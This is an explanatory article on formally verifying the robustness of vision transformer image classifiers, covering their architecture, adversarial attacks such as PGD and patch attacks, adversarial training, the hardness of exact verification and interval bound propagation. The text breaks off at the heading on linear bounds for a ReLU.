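# Formal verification of vision transformers: proving the robustness of image classifiers built on attention

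## How does a vision transformer classify an image, and what would it mean to prove it robust?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches and passing information between them through a mechanism called self-attention. Google researchers introduced the design in 2020, taking it almost unchanged from language models, and it is now a standard part of image classifiers and of chatbots that accept pictures. As with other neural networks, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can flip a vision transformer's answer from the right class to a wrong one. Formal verification tries to rule out such failures by proof. Given a trained network, an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within the limit.

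Whether a robustness proof is feasible depends on the arithmetic that turns pixels into a class label, so it helps to follow one image through the whole model.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described vision transformers in several sizes. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels on a side, and it has about 86 million trained parameters. If its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the input consists of 150,528 numbers.

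The network splits the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network lays out each patch's numbers as a vector and multiplies it by a trained matrix, which gives a new vector whose length is the width of the model. The width of ViT-B/16 also happens to be 768, while the "Large" model turns the same 768 numbers into 1,024. The new vector, called a token, represents the patch in the rest of the network.

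The tokens do not yet record where their patches were in the photograph, so the network adds a trained position vector to each one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the patches row by row and found no gain from supplying explicit row and column coordinates. Leaving out position altogether lowered accuracy from about 64% to 61% in a quick test with five labelled examples per class on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the layout of the grid from the data.

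One more token joins the sequence. The class token starts as the same trained vector for every photograph and corresponds to no patch. Its job is to collect information from the others, and the classification at the end depends on it alone. That brings the total to 197 tokens:

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_{196}$ are the flattened patches, $E$ is the trained matrix and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position vectors. The computation so far is easy to verify because every token entry is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the largest possible change in the entry, in either direction, is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

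### Inside an encoder block

The tokens now pass through 12 encoder blocks, which have the same structure but different weights. Each block first applies layer normalization to every token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with trained constants. The block then applies self-attention to the normalized tokens.

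In self-attention, trained matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors, its query, its key and its value. ViT-B/16 does this 12 times in parallel, in 12 "heads", and within one head each of these vectors has $d = 64$ entries. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all 197 tokens gives three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

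The product $QK^{\top}$ is a 197-by-197 table of scores. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ keeps the scores moderate. Softmax then replaces each score $s_j$ in a row $s_1, \dots, s_{197}$ with $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, which turns the row into positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying by $V$ gives every token a weighted average of all 197 value vectors.

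Softmax turns a row of scores 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 3 changes all three weights, to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The network joins the outputs of the 12 heads end to end, mixes them with another trained matrix, and adds the block's original input back in. This last step is a residual connection. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network, usually called the MLP, which works on each token separately. After another layer normalization it expands the token from 768 entries to 3,072, applies a function called GELU to each entry, and shrinks the token back to 768. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, so strongly negative inputs come out near zero and large positive ones almost unchanged, with a smooth bend between. A second residual connection closes the block. With LN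 for layer normalization and MSA for the 12-headed attention, the whole block is

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

After the twelfth block, the network normalizes the class token once more and passes it to the classification head. In the fine-tuned model, the head is a single matrix that turns the token's 768 numbers into one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

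For one photograph, ViT-B/16 computes roughly 5.6 million attention weights and applies GELU about 7.3 million times. The number of operations alone makes verification hard, and attention adds a second difficulty because its weights depend on the photograph, whereas an ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training. A small change to the pixels changes the queries, keys and values together, so the output contains products of uncertain quantities, along with an exponential and a division. Verifiers have needed special methods to bound the output.

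### The contrast with convolutional networks

Before 2020 the usual image classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each unit in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the same filter applies everywhere. Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out nearly all of this structure. Their model cuts the image into patches but otherwise has to learn spatial relations from data, and some heads in its lowest layers spread their attention over most of the image. This matters for verification because one altered pixel can affect every token in the first block of a vision transformer, whereas its influence widens gradually from layer to layer in a convolutional network.

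Because of this freedom, vision transformers need more training data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ViT-B/16 reached 77.9% accuracy, and early vision transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Pre-training on a private Google collection of about 300 million images raised ViT-B/16's accuracy to 84.2% and the Large model's from 76.5% to 87.1%, and the transformers became more accurate than the convolutional networks.

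Transformers have since become the default backbone in computer vision, as Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026) put it in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components*. Recent vision-language models such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL still encode images with essentially the 2020 architecture (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *ViT-5*), so a method that could verify the original would still be relevant.

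Vision transformers have only a small lead over convolutional networks of similar size. Wang and colleagues' modernized transformer reaches 84.2% on ImageNet with 87 million parameters, against 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. Accuracy on this test has largely levelled off. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images, then distilled it into smaller transformers and ConvNeXts. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 83.6% for the B/16-size DINOv3 model with its weights frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), VMamba, a newer kind of encoder, did better overall than a vision transformer when each served as the image encoder in the same vision-language model, with matched training data and resolution.

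### Adversarial examples

An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail when a photograph is changed very slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible pattern, computed by maximizing the network's error. The same pattern could also cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples.

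In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation based on linearity. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values of a photograph, scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight has magnitude $m$. If each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score, and the total shift is about $590m$. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about $1.5m$. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with a perturbation of about one such step per pixel.

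The calculation also explains why random noise is a poor test of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on randomly perturbed digits reduced that error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

Their attack takes one step: compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a stronger version with many small steps, projected gradient descent or PGD. The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeats

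$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on the true class $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of its range. If the answer does not flip, the attacker can start again from another random point. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

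### What there is to prove

The permitted range needs an exact definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ perturbation, in which every pixel value may move by at most ε, all at once. The number ε is the perturbation radius. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $j$ on image $x$, and let $y$ be the true class. The network is robust at $x$ with radius ε if

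$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every class } j \neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. This is local robustness, and the word "local" matters. The statement concerns one image and one radius. A proof for one photograph of a dog implies nothing about the next photograph, and nothing about a rotation or a change of lighting that moves some pixel by more than ε.

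The set of permitted images is enormous even when ε is tiny. With ε = 1/255, each 8-bit value that is not already at an extreme has three options, so a photograph can have up to $3^{150{,}528}$ variants, a number with more than 71,000 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so verifiers usually treat the pixels as continuous and reason about the whole set at once.

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, frames verification as a search for a counterexample. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the specification describes an input within the permitted range for which the network chooses a different class. The verifier proves the property by showing that no such input exists, or refutes it by finding one. If the tool runs out of time or stops without an answer, the case stays undecided.

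### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

PGD can show that a network is not robust, but not that it is. If PGD finds an image that flips the answer, anyone can check the result by running the network on that image. If it finds none, one may still exist, because the gradient describes the error surface only near the current image, and the surface has many separate peaks that a search from other starting points might reach.

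Mądry and colleagues examined this risk by restarting PGD 100,000 times for several images. The peaks it reached all had similar heights, with no outliers. This is decent evidence for their conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better. They conceded that their experiments could not rule out an isolated peak that is far higher, and one such peak is enough to make the claim of robustness false.

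Many verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin $f_y(x') - f_j(x')$ over the whole permitted set, for each wrong class $j$. If all the bounds are positive, the property holds. Suppose the smallest true margin is 0.8. A lower bound of 0.3 is loose but still proves robustness, while a bound of −0.5 is too loose to prove it, even though the network is robust. From a negative bound alone, we can't tell whether the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose.

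A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. But without soundness a verifier's proofs can't be trusted, and the scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

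Rounding complicates soundness in practice. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues note, but actual networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. When two scores are almost equal, the running program can give a different result from the one proved. For 2026, the organizers required every counterexample to lie strictly within the specified input range and evaluated it on one fixed software set-up. They acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

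### The cost of an exact answer

Complete verification takes a lot of computation even for networks much simpler than a transformer. In some networks, the only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which ReLUs receive positive inputs, the network is linear and routine to check. But with $n$ ReLUs, there are up to $2^n$ combinations to check.

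Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no clever method avoids this blow-up in every case, unless a great many other hard problems are easy too. They showed how to turn 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle of logic, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let the network have one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not $c$" as $1 - c$. For a clause whose three parts have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a single ReLU computes

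$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results over all the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has been solved, so a fast method for deciding which outputs a network can reach would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. Since the permitted inputs include fractions, the construction needs additional ReLUs that keep each input close to 0 or 1.

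The verification problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof, including in its handling of fractional inputs. They also proved that the problem stays hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

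Such results concern the worst case. In practice, the sound and complete verifier that Katz and colleagues built could ignore many ReLUs, which let it prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Verifying ViT-B/16 is much harder. The model requires millions of GELU evaluations, and neither GELU nor softmax is piecewise linear, so splitting units into cases no longer leaves a linear problem.

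*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. It proves that no algorithm can always decide this for one idealized class of transformers with inputs of unlimited length. That result doesn't apply to a vision transformer at a fixed resolution, because it always receives the same number of tokens. When input length is limited, the question becomes decidable but is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is stated. The paper also notes that the methods then available for verifying transformers were all incomplete.

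### Two accuracies with the truth in between

A verifier that cannot decide every case is still useful, particularly alongside an attack. Suppose a network correctly classifies 70 of 100 unperturbed test images. The other 30 are already wrong, so they cannot count as robust. At a fixed radius ε, PGD changes the answer on 20 of the 70 and fails on the other 50, so the empirical robust accuracy is 50%. If a sound verifier then proves robustness for 30 of those 50, the certified accuracy is 30%.

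The share of images on which the network is robust is at least 30%, because the verifier proved robustness for that many, and at most 50%, because a wrong answer was found for every other image. The remaining 20 images are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and others may be robust even though the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. A better attack can only lower the upper figure, and a better verifier can only raise the lower one. Readers need both figures to know how wide the gap is.

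## What have attacks and stress tests found about vision transformers?

A handful of studies in the first half of 2021 gave vision transformers a reputation for being harder to fool than convolutional networks. These studies compared the two designs under attack and on damaged or unusual images. Later studies with better-matched models found that most of the advantage disappeared against ℓ∞ attacks and part of it remained on unusual images, while transformers did worse than convolutional networks against some attacks on a single patch. The attack results also set an upper limit on the share of images that any verifier could prove robust.

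The studies used four kinds of test, and a good result on one implies little about the others. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel by up to ε, and is the only one of the four that the earlier definition of local robustness covers. A patch attack changes only one or a few small squares, but often by any amount. Natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, involve no attacker. The usual benchmark for them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Distribution shift means pictures unlike those in the training set. ImageNet-R collects paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes, Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture but keeps shapes, and ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassified.

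### The first comparisons

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared vision transformers with ResNets of many sizes. The models were pre-trained on about 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On natural corruptions and on ImageNet-R, transformers trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images did worse than ResNets of comparable size, but those pre-trained on 300 million images did better and gained more from added parameters. After the largest pre-training, transformers also did better on ImageNet-A, though the team warned that its photographs might be harder for ResNets by design.

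The team also tested ℓ∞ robustness by attacking 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD, letting each pixel change by up to one grey level (1/255). Even the transformers trained only on ImageNet, which were weaker against fog and blur, withstood these attacks better than ResNets of equal size.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also searched a grid of 2,511 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 16 pixels) for the worst one. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy.

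Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the strongest early case for transformers in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They ran PGD and AutoAttack against publicly available models on 1,000 images. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, three of which use the network's gradients and one of which only queries its outputs. At a radius of 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%. A ResNet-50 variant kept 13.2%, and the best convolutional network kept 21.6%. These gaps are large, but the radius is only about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. At 0.01, or roughly 2.5/255, every model's accuracy was at or near zero.

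Shao and colleagues traced the difference to fine detail. They split each PGD perturbation into a high-frequency part, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, and a low-frequency part, which varies gradually, and added each part to the image separately. At radius 0.01, the low-frequency part left the ResNet-50 variant with 59.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 55.8%. The high-frequency part left them with 3.3% and 33.4%. Putting a convolutional network in front of the transformer raised its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 84.0% but cut its accuracy under the high-frequency part to 7.3%. They suggest that transformers learn fewer of the edge-like, high-frequency features that help on clean images but are easy to disturb.

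Shao and colleagues also compared robustness guarantees using randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a radius from the votes. They placed a trained denoiser in front of each classifier. For perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 over the whole image, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16 and 44.8% for DeiT-S/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet alone. ResNet-50 reached 26.8% and the newer ConvNeXt-S 34.8%. Much of the transformers' lead was probably present even without an attack. ViT-S/16 correctly classified 64.8% of noisy, denoised images and ResNet-50 only 47.8%, and Shao and colleagues found the ResNet's denoiser harder to train. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the transformer on its own.

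### Attacks that do not carry over

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found no advantage for transformers when the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients directly. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.062 (about 16/255), PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven models tested, both transformers and convolutional networks, to 0%. This is compatible with the result of Shao and colleagues, because the architectures differ in robustness only at much smaller radii.

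Mahmood and colleagues found, surprisingly, that adversarial examples computed for a transformer usually failed to fool a ResNet-style model, and vice versa. On ImageNet, examples made for the ResNet-50-sized version of BiT, a family of ResNet-style models, fooled ViT-L/16 only 11.8% of the time. Examples made for ViT-L/16 fooled the BiT model 34.3% of the time. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found poor transfer at their much smaller radius. Patterns computed for a transformer lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and those computed for a ResNet lowered a transformer's by at most 0.6.

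Mahmood and colleagues tried to use this poor transfer as a defence by combining a transformer with a BiT model. The pair resisted attackers who could only query it or build substitute models, but failed against an attacker who had both sets of weights and could attack the two models together. Poor transfer therefore means that the two architectures have different adversarial examples. A robustness proof for either one has to rule out all of its adversarial examples, including those that attacks on other models would not find.

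### Missing patches

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested occlusion by dividing each ImageNet photograph into the usual 196 patches and blacking out a random selection. With half the patches gone, DeiT-S still classified 70% of images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches gone. Attention maps showed that the transformers' later layers concentrated on the patches that were still visible, which may explain their accuracy.

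The set-up favoured the transformer in two ways. First, the black squares lined up with DeiT's patches, so each square spoiled exactly one token, while the ResNet's filters slid across the borders of every square. Second, DeiT was trained on heavily altered images, some with pieces pasted in from other photographs, and the ResNet was not. Naseer and colleagues' results from their separate test on natural corruptions hint at how much this training matters. DeiT-S had an error score of 54.6 and the plain ResNet-50 had 76.7, but a ResNet-50 trained with one augmentation method had 65.3, which closes about half the gap.

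Random occlusion tests average-case robustness, so DeiT-S can tolerate losing 98 randomly chosen patches and still be vulnerable to one patch whose contents an attacker chooses.

### What matched training changed

The early comparisons varied more than the architecture. Some compared ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, to ResNet-50, with 25 million. Pre-training data also differed, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues had shown that data alone can reverse which architecture is more robust to natural corruptions. Augmentation, which distorts and mixes training images, matters because it can train a model on the same kinds of distortion used in a test. Even minor components can affect the results. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that two normalization techniques, which BiT uses and standard transformers do not, substantially change a ResNet's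 resistance to patch attacks.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared the transformer DeiT-S with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy. The models have 22 and 25 million parameters, and after 100 passes through ImageNet they reached 76.8% and 76.9% accuracy. Under AutoAttack at radius 0.001, the transformer had a small lead, with 22.1% accuracy against 17.8%. At 4/255, the standard radius for this benchmark, both scored zero.

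The team then trained DeiT-S and the ResNet on adversarial examples and compared them at 4/255. DeiT-S had the higher robust accuracy, 35.5% to 26.4%. The lead vanished when they replaced the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, so the whole difference came from a component unrelated to attention. The team's explanation is that the sharp corner in ReLU weakens adversarial training. They also tried other parts of the transformer's training recipe on the ResNet, but its optimizer made adversarial training collapse and its heavy augmentation made it unstable.

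The table gives their results for each kind of test. The middle column shows the ResNet's results after the most helpful changes to its training or activation function.

| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adjusted | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, after adversarial training (accuracy, %) | 26.4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Textured patches pasted on the image (accuracy, %) | 19.7 | 52.4 | 47.7 |
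| Natural corruptions, ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Distribution shift, ImageNet-A (accuracy, %) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Distribution shift, Stylized-ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

The patch result was due to augmentation. Most of the ResNet's gain came from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and so resembles the attack. On corrupted and shifted images, though, the ResNet did not match the transformer with any training recipe. Training the ResNet to imitate DeiT-S did not give it the transformer's advantage either, and a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet kept most of that advantage. Bai and colleagues concluded that the self-attention-like architecture was responsible for the advantage.

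That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in much more than attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) identified several features of the transformer design other than attention that help on shifted data. Shao and colleagues defended the use of separately tuned public models, arguing that a shared training recipe may suit one architecture better than another. Their objection is fair, and it means that no single comparison can isolate the effect of attention. But the ℓ∞ advantage disappeared after a change of activation function, so it is hard to attribute that advantage to attention.

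### One altered patch

A vision transformer processes an image in patches, which makes individual patches an obvious target. Gu and colleagues trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same settings, then damaged individual patches in two ways. They measured each model's fooling rate, which is the share of images it got wrong after the change, counting only images that both models had originally classified correctly.

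The transformer DeiT-small withstood natural corruption better than ResNet-50 but was more vulnerable to adversarial patches. Noise, blur or similar damage to 96 of the 196 patches fooled DeiT-small 7.4% of the time and ResNet-50 18.2%. A single adversarial patch, covering half a percent of the image, fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6%. Two adversarial patches raised those rates to 95.4% and 59.3%.

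Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, found the same reversal in publicly released models. DeiT-S was 18.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 against an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.001, but 16.3 points less accurate when the attack could change one patch without limit. Which architecture was more accurate also depended strongly on how many pixels in the patch the attack changed and by how much.

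The softmax inside attention offers an explanation. If all 197 tokens have equal scores in some row, each receives a weight of about 0.5%. Raise one token's score by 8 and its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 196} \approx 0.94,$$

so the output for that row is almost entirely the altered patch's value vector. The patch has a single key, which every other token's query is compared with, so the same change can raise its weight in many rows at once. After one block, tokens all over the image may carry its contents. A convolutional layer, with its fixed weights and small neighbourhoods, gives an altered patch no such leverage.

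The same mechanism explains the good result on natural corruption. A noisy patch usually gets a low attention score and so has little effect on the other tokens, whereas an attacker searches for patch contents that get a high score.

Gu and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Two models were about as hard to fool as a ResNet: MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches but has no attention, and Swin, a transformer whose attention works only within local windows. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, which flattens the weights, made DeiT more robust with little loss of accuracy. In the example above, halving the scores would reduce the altered token's weight from 94% to 22%. Complete takeover was not typical in their measurements. The most sensitive point in the image lay inside the adversarial patch for only 8.3% of patches on DeiT-small, though this was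 still more than the 0.17% on ResNet-50.

These findings seem to contradict the patch row in the table above and the results of Naseer and colleagues, who found transformers more resistant to patches, but the attacks were different. Bai and colleagues pasted textures from a fixed collection, and Naseer and colleagues used one universal pattern for all images. Gu and colleagues optimized every pixel of the patch for each image and aligned the patch with the transformer's grid. When they placed it at random instead, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the ResNet's. How well a transformer resists patches therefore depends a good deal on how closely the attack fits its architecture.

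If a patch can change freely, its attention weight in a row of the attention matrix can lie almost anywhere between zero and one. A sound verifier has to allow for all of those weights together with every value vector the patch could produce.

### Adversarial training

Since ordinary models score zero at 4/255, there is nothing at that radius for a verifier to prove about them. Adversarial training changes this. It fits the network to the worst perturbation of each training image instead of the image itself:

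$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so a few steps of PGD approximate it.

Adversarial training at first worked badly on transformers. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because heavy augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised accuracy to about 44%. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, had more success by dropping the heavy augmentation. They also increased ε gradually and used stronger weight decay, a penalty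 on large weights. On XCiT-S, a transformer with a modified form of attention, the usual recipe gave 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and theirs added 13.1 points. Their best model reached 47.6%, ahead of the other ImageNet models in 2022 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers.

Singh, Croce and Hein returned to heavy augmentation the following spring in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). They found that starting from a network already trained to classify clean images made heavy augmentation usable from the first step. Adding it raised accuracy under attack from 41.6% to 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 39.1% to 39.2% for ViT-S. ViT-S gained mainly from the better starting point and from training six times as long.

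They also replaced the transformer's patch projection with a convolutional stem, a stack of four small convolutional layers. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after the full recipe. All four models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The last two columns show their accuracy against perturbations not used in training, measured by Euclidean length (ℓ2) and by the sum of all the absolute changes (ℓ1).

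| Model | Clean images | ℓ∞, radius 4/255 | ℓ2, radius 2 | ℓ1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with new stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with new stem | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The convolutional network has a narrow lead in the norm used for training, and the transformer has a narrow lead in the others. The stem matters more than the choice between the two architectures, at least for norms other than ℓ∞. The stem's benefit also suggests that the frequency explanation needs qualifying. Shao and colleagues found that putting convolutional layers in front of an ordinarily trained transformer made it more fragile, but a small stack of them made the adversarially trained ViT-S more robust.

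The best large model of Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% at 4/255. These figures date from 2023, so they don't show which architecture leads RobustBench in 2026. For verification, the relevant result is the rough size of the gain. Adversarial training raised the share of test images that transformers classify correctly under attack at this radius from zero to nearly half. However, the stem makes verification harder because its layers include normalization and GELU. The tokens that enter the first attention block are therefore no longer plain weighted sums of pixels, whose ranges can be computed exactly.

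### What stronger attacks cannot settle

The accuracies under attack in this section are upper limits on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower them considerably. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at radius 0.001, compared with 28.2% for the ResNet-50 variant. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced Swin-S to 7.9% and the ResNet to 13.2%, reversing their ranking. A still stronger attack might reverse it again. Some of the early evidence comes from much weaker attacks than these, such as the five steps of PGD that Naseer and colleagues used.

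It is also unsafe to stop testing when an attack no longer improves. For the adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues, accuracy fell from 43.95% with 5 steps of PGD to 41.03% with 10, 40.34% with 50 and 40.32% with 100. AutoAttack, which searches in different ways, lowered it to 35.50%.

A search can in principle be exhaustive when the attacker can vary only a few numbers. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built GeoRobust, a tool that looks for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling. These transformations are described by only four numbers, so the tool can divide the range of possibilities into ever smaller boxes and test the centre of each. If the network's output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, the search will eventually come arbitrarily close to the true worst case. If the search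 stops early, its lower bound on the margin is not proven, because it depends on a rate estimated from the points tested. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust to these transformations.

The approach does not extend to ℓ∞ perturbations. Cutting each of four ranges into thirds three times gives at most 531,441 boxes, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of a photograph involves 150,528 ranges. For the adversarially trained DeiT-S, attacks therefore show only that at most 35.5% of images have no adversarial example within 4/255.

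## How do verifiers built for language models bound an attention layer?

Many verifiers compute their lower bounds on the margin between classes by bound propagation. They start from the range of each input value and work out limits on every later value, layer by layer. By 2018 researchers could do this quickly for networks built from fixed weights and simple activation functions such as ReLU. A team at Tsinghua University and UCLA extended the method to attention in 2020. The networks they verified classified sentences, but attention does the same arithmetic on words as on image patches.

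### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest form of bound propagation keeps one interval for each value in the network. Simple rules combine the intervals:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

The product of a value in $[a, b]$ and a value in $[c, d]$ lies between the smallest and the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the exponential, applying the function to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules from the input to the class scores. Each rule covers every possible combination of values, so the method is sound.

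Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because an interval holds no information about how a value depends on the input. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 3, and $f = \text{ReLU}(x) - x$. The ReLU's output lies in [0, 3], so the subtraction rule gives $f$ the interval [−3, 4]. But $f$ is 0 whenever $x$ is positive and $-x$ otherwise, so its true range is [0, 1]. For $f$ to reach −3, the ReLU would have to output 0 when $x$ is 3, but ReLU(3) is 3.

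*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) attributes the loose bounds that interval analysis gives on neural networks to this dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) says that the problem particularly affects deep networks. Each layer combines the units of the previous layer many times, and the interval rules treat every appearance of a unit as a separate unknown. Attention makes the problem worse because the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens.

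### Linear bounds on one ReLU

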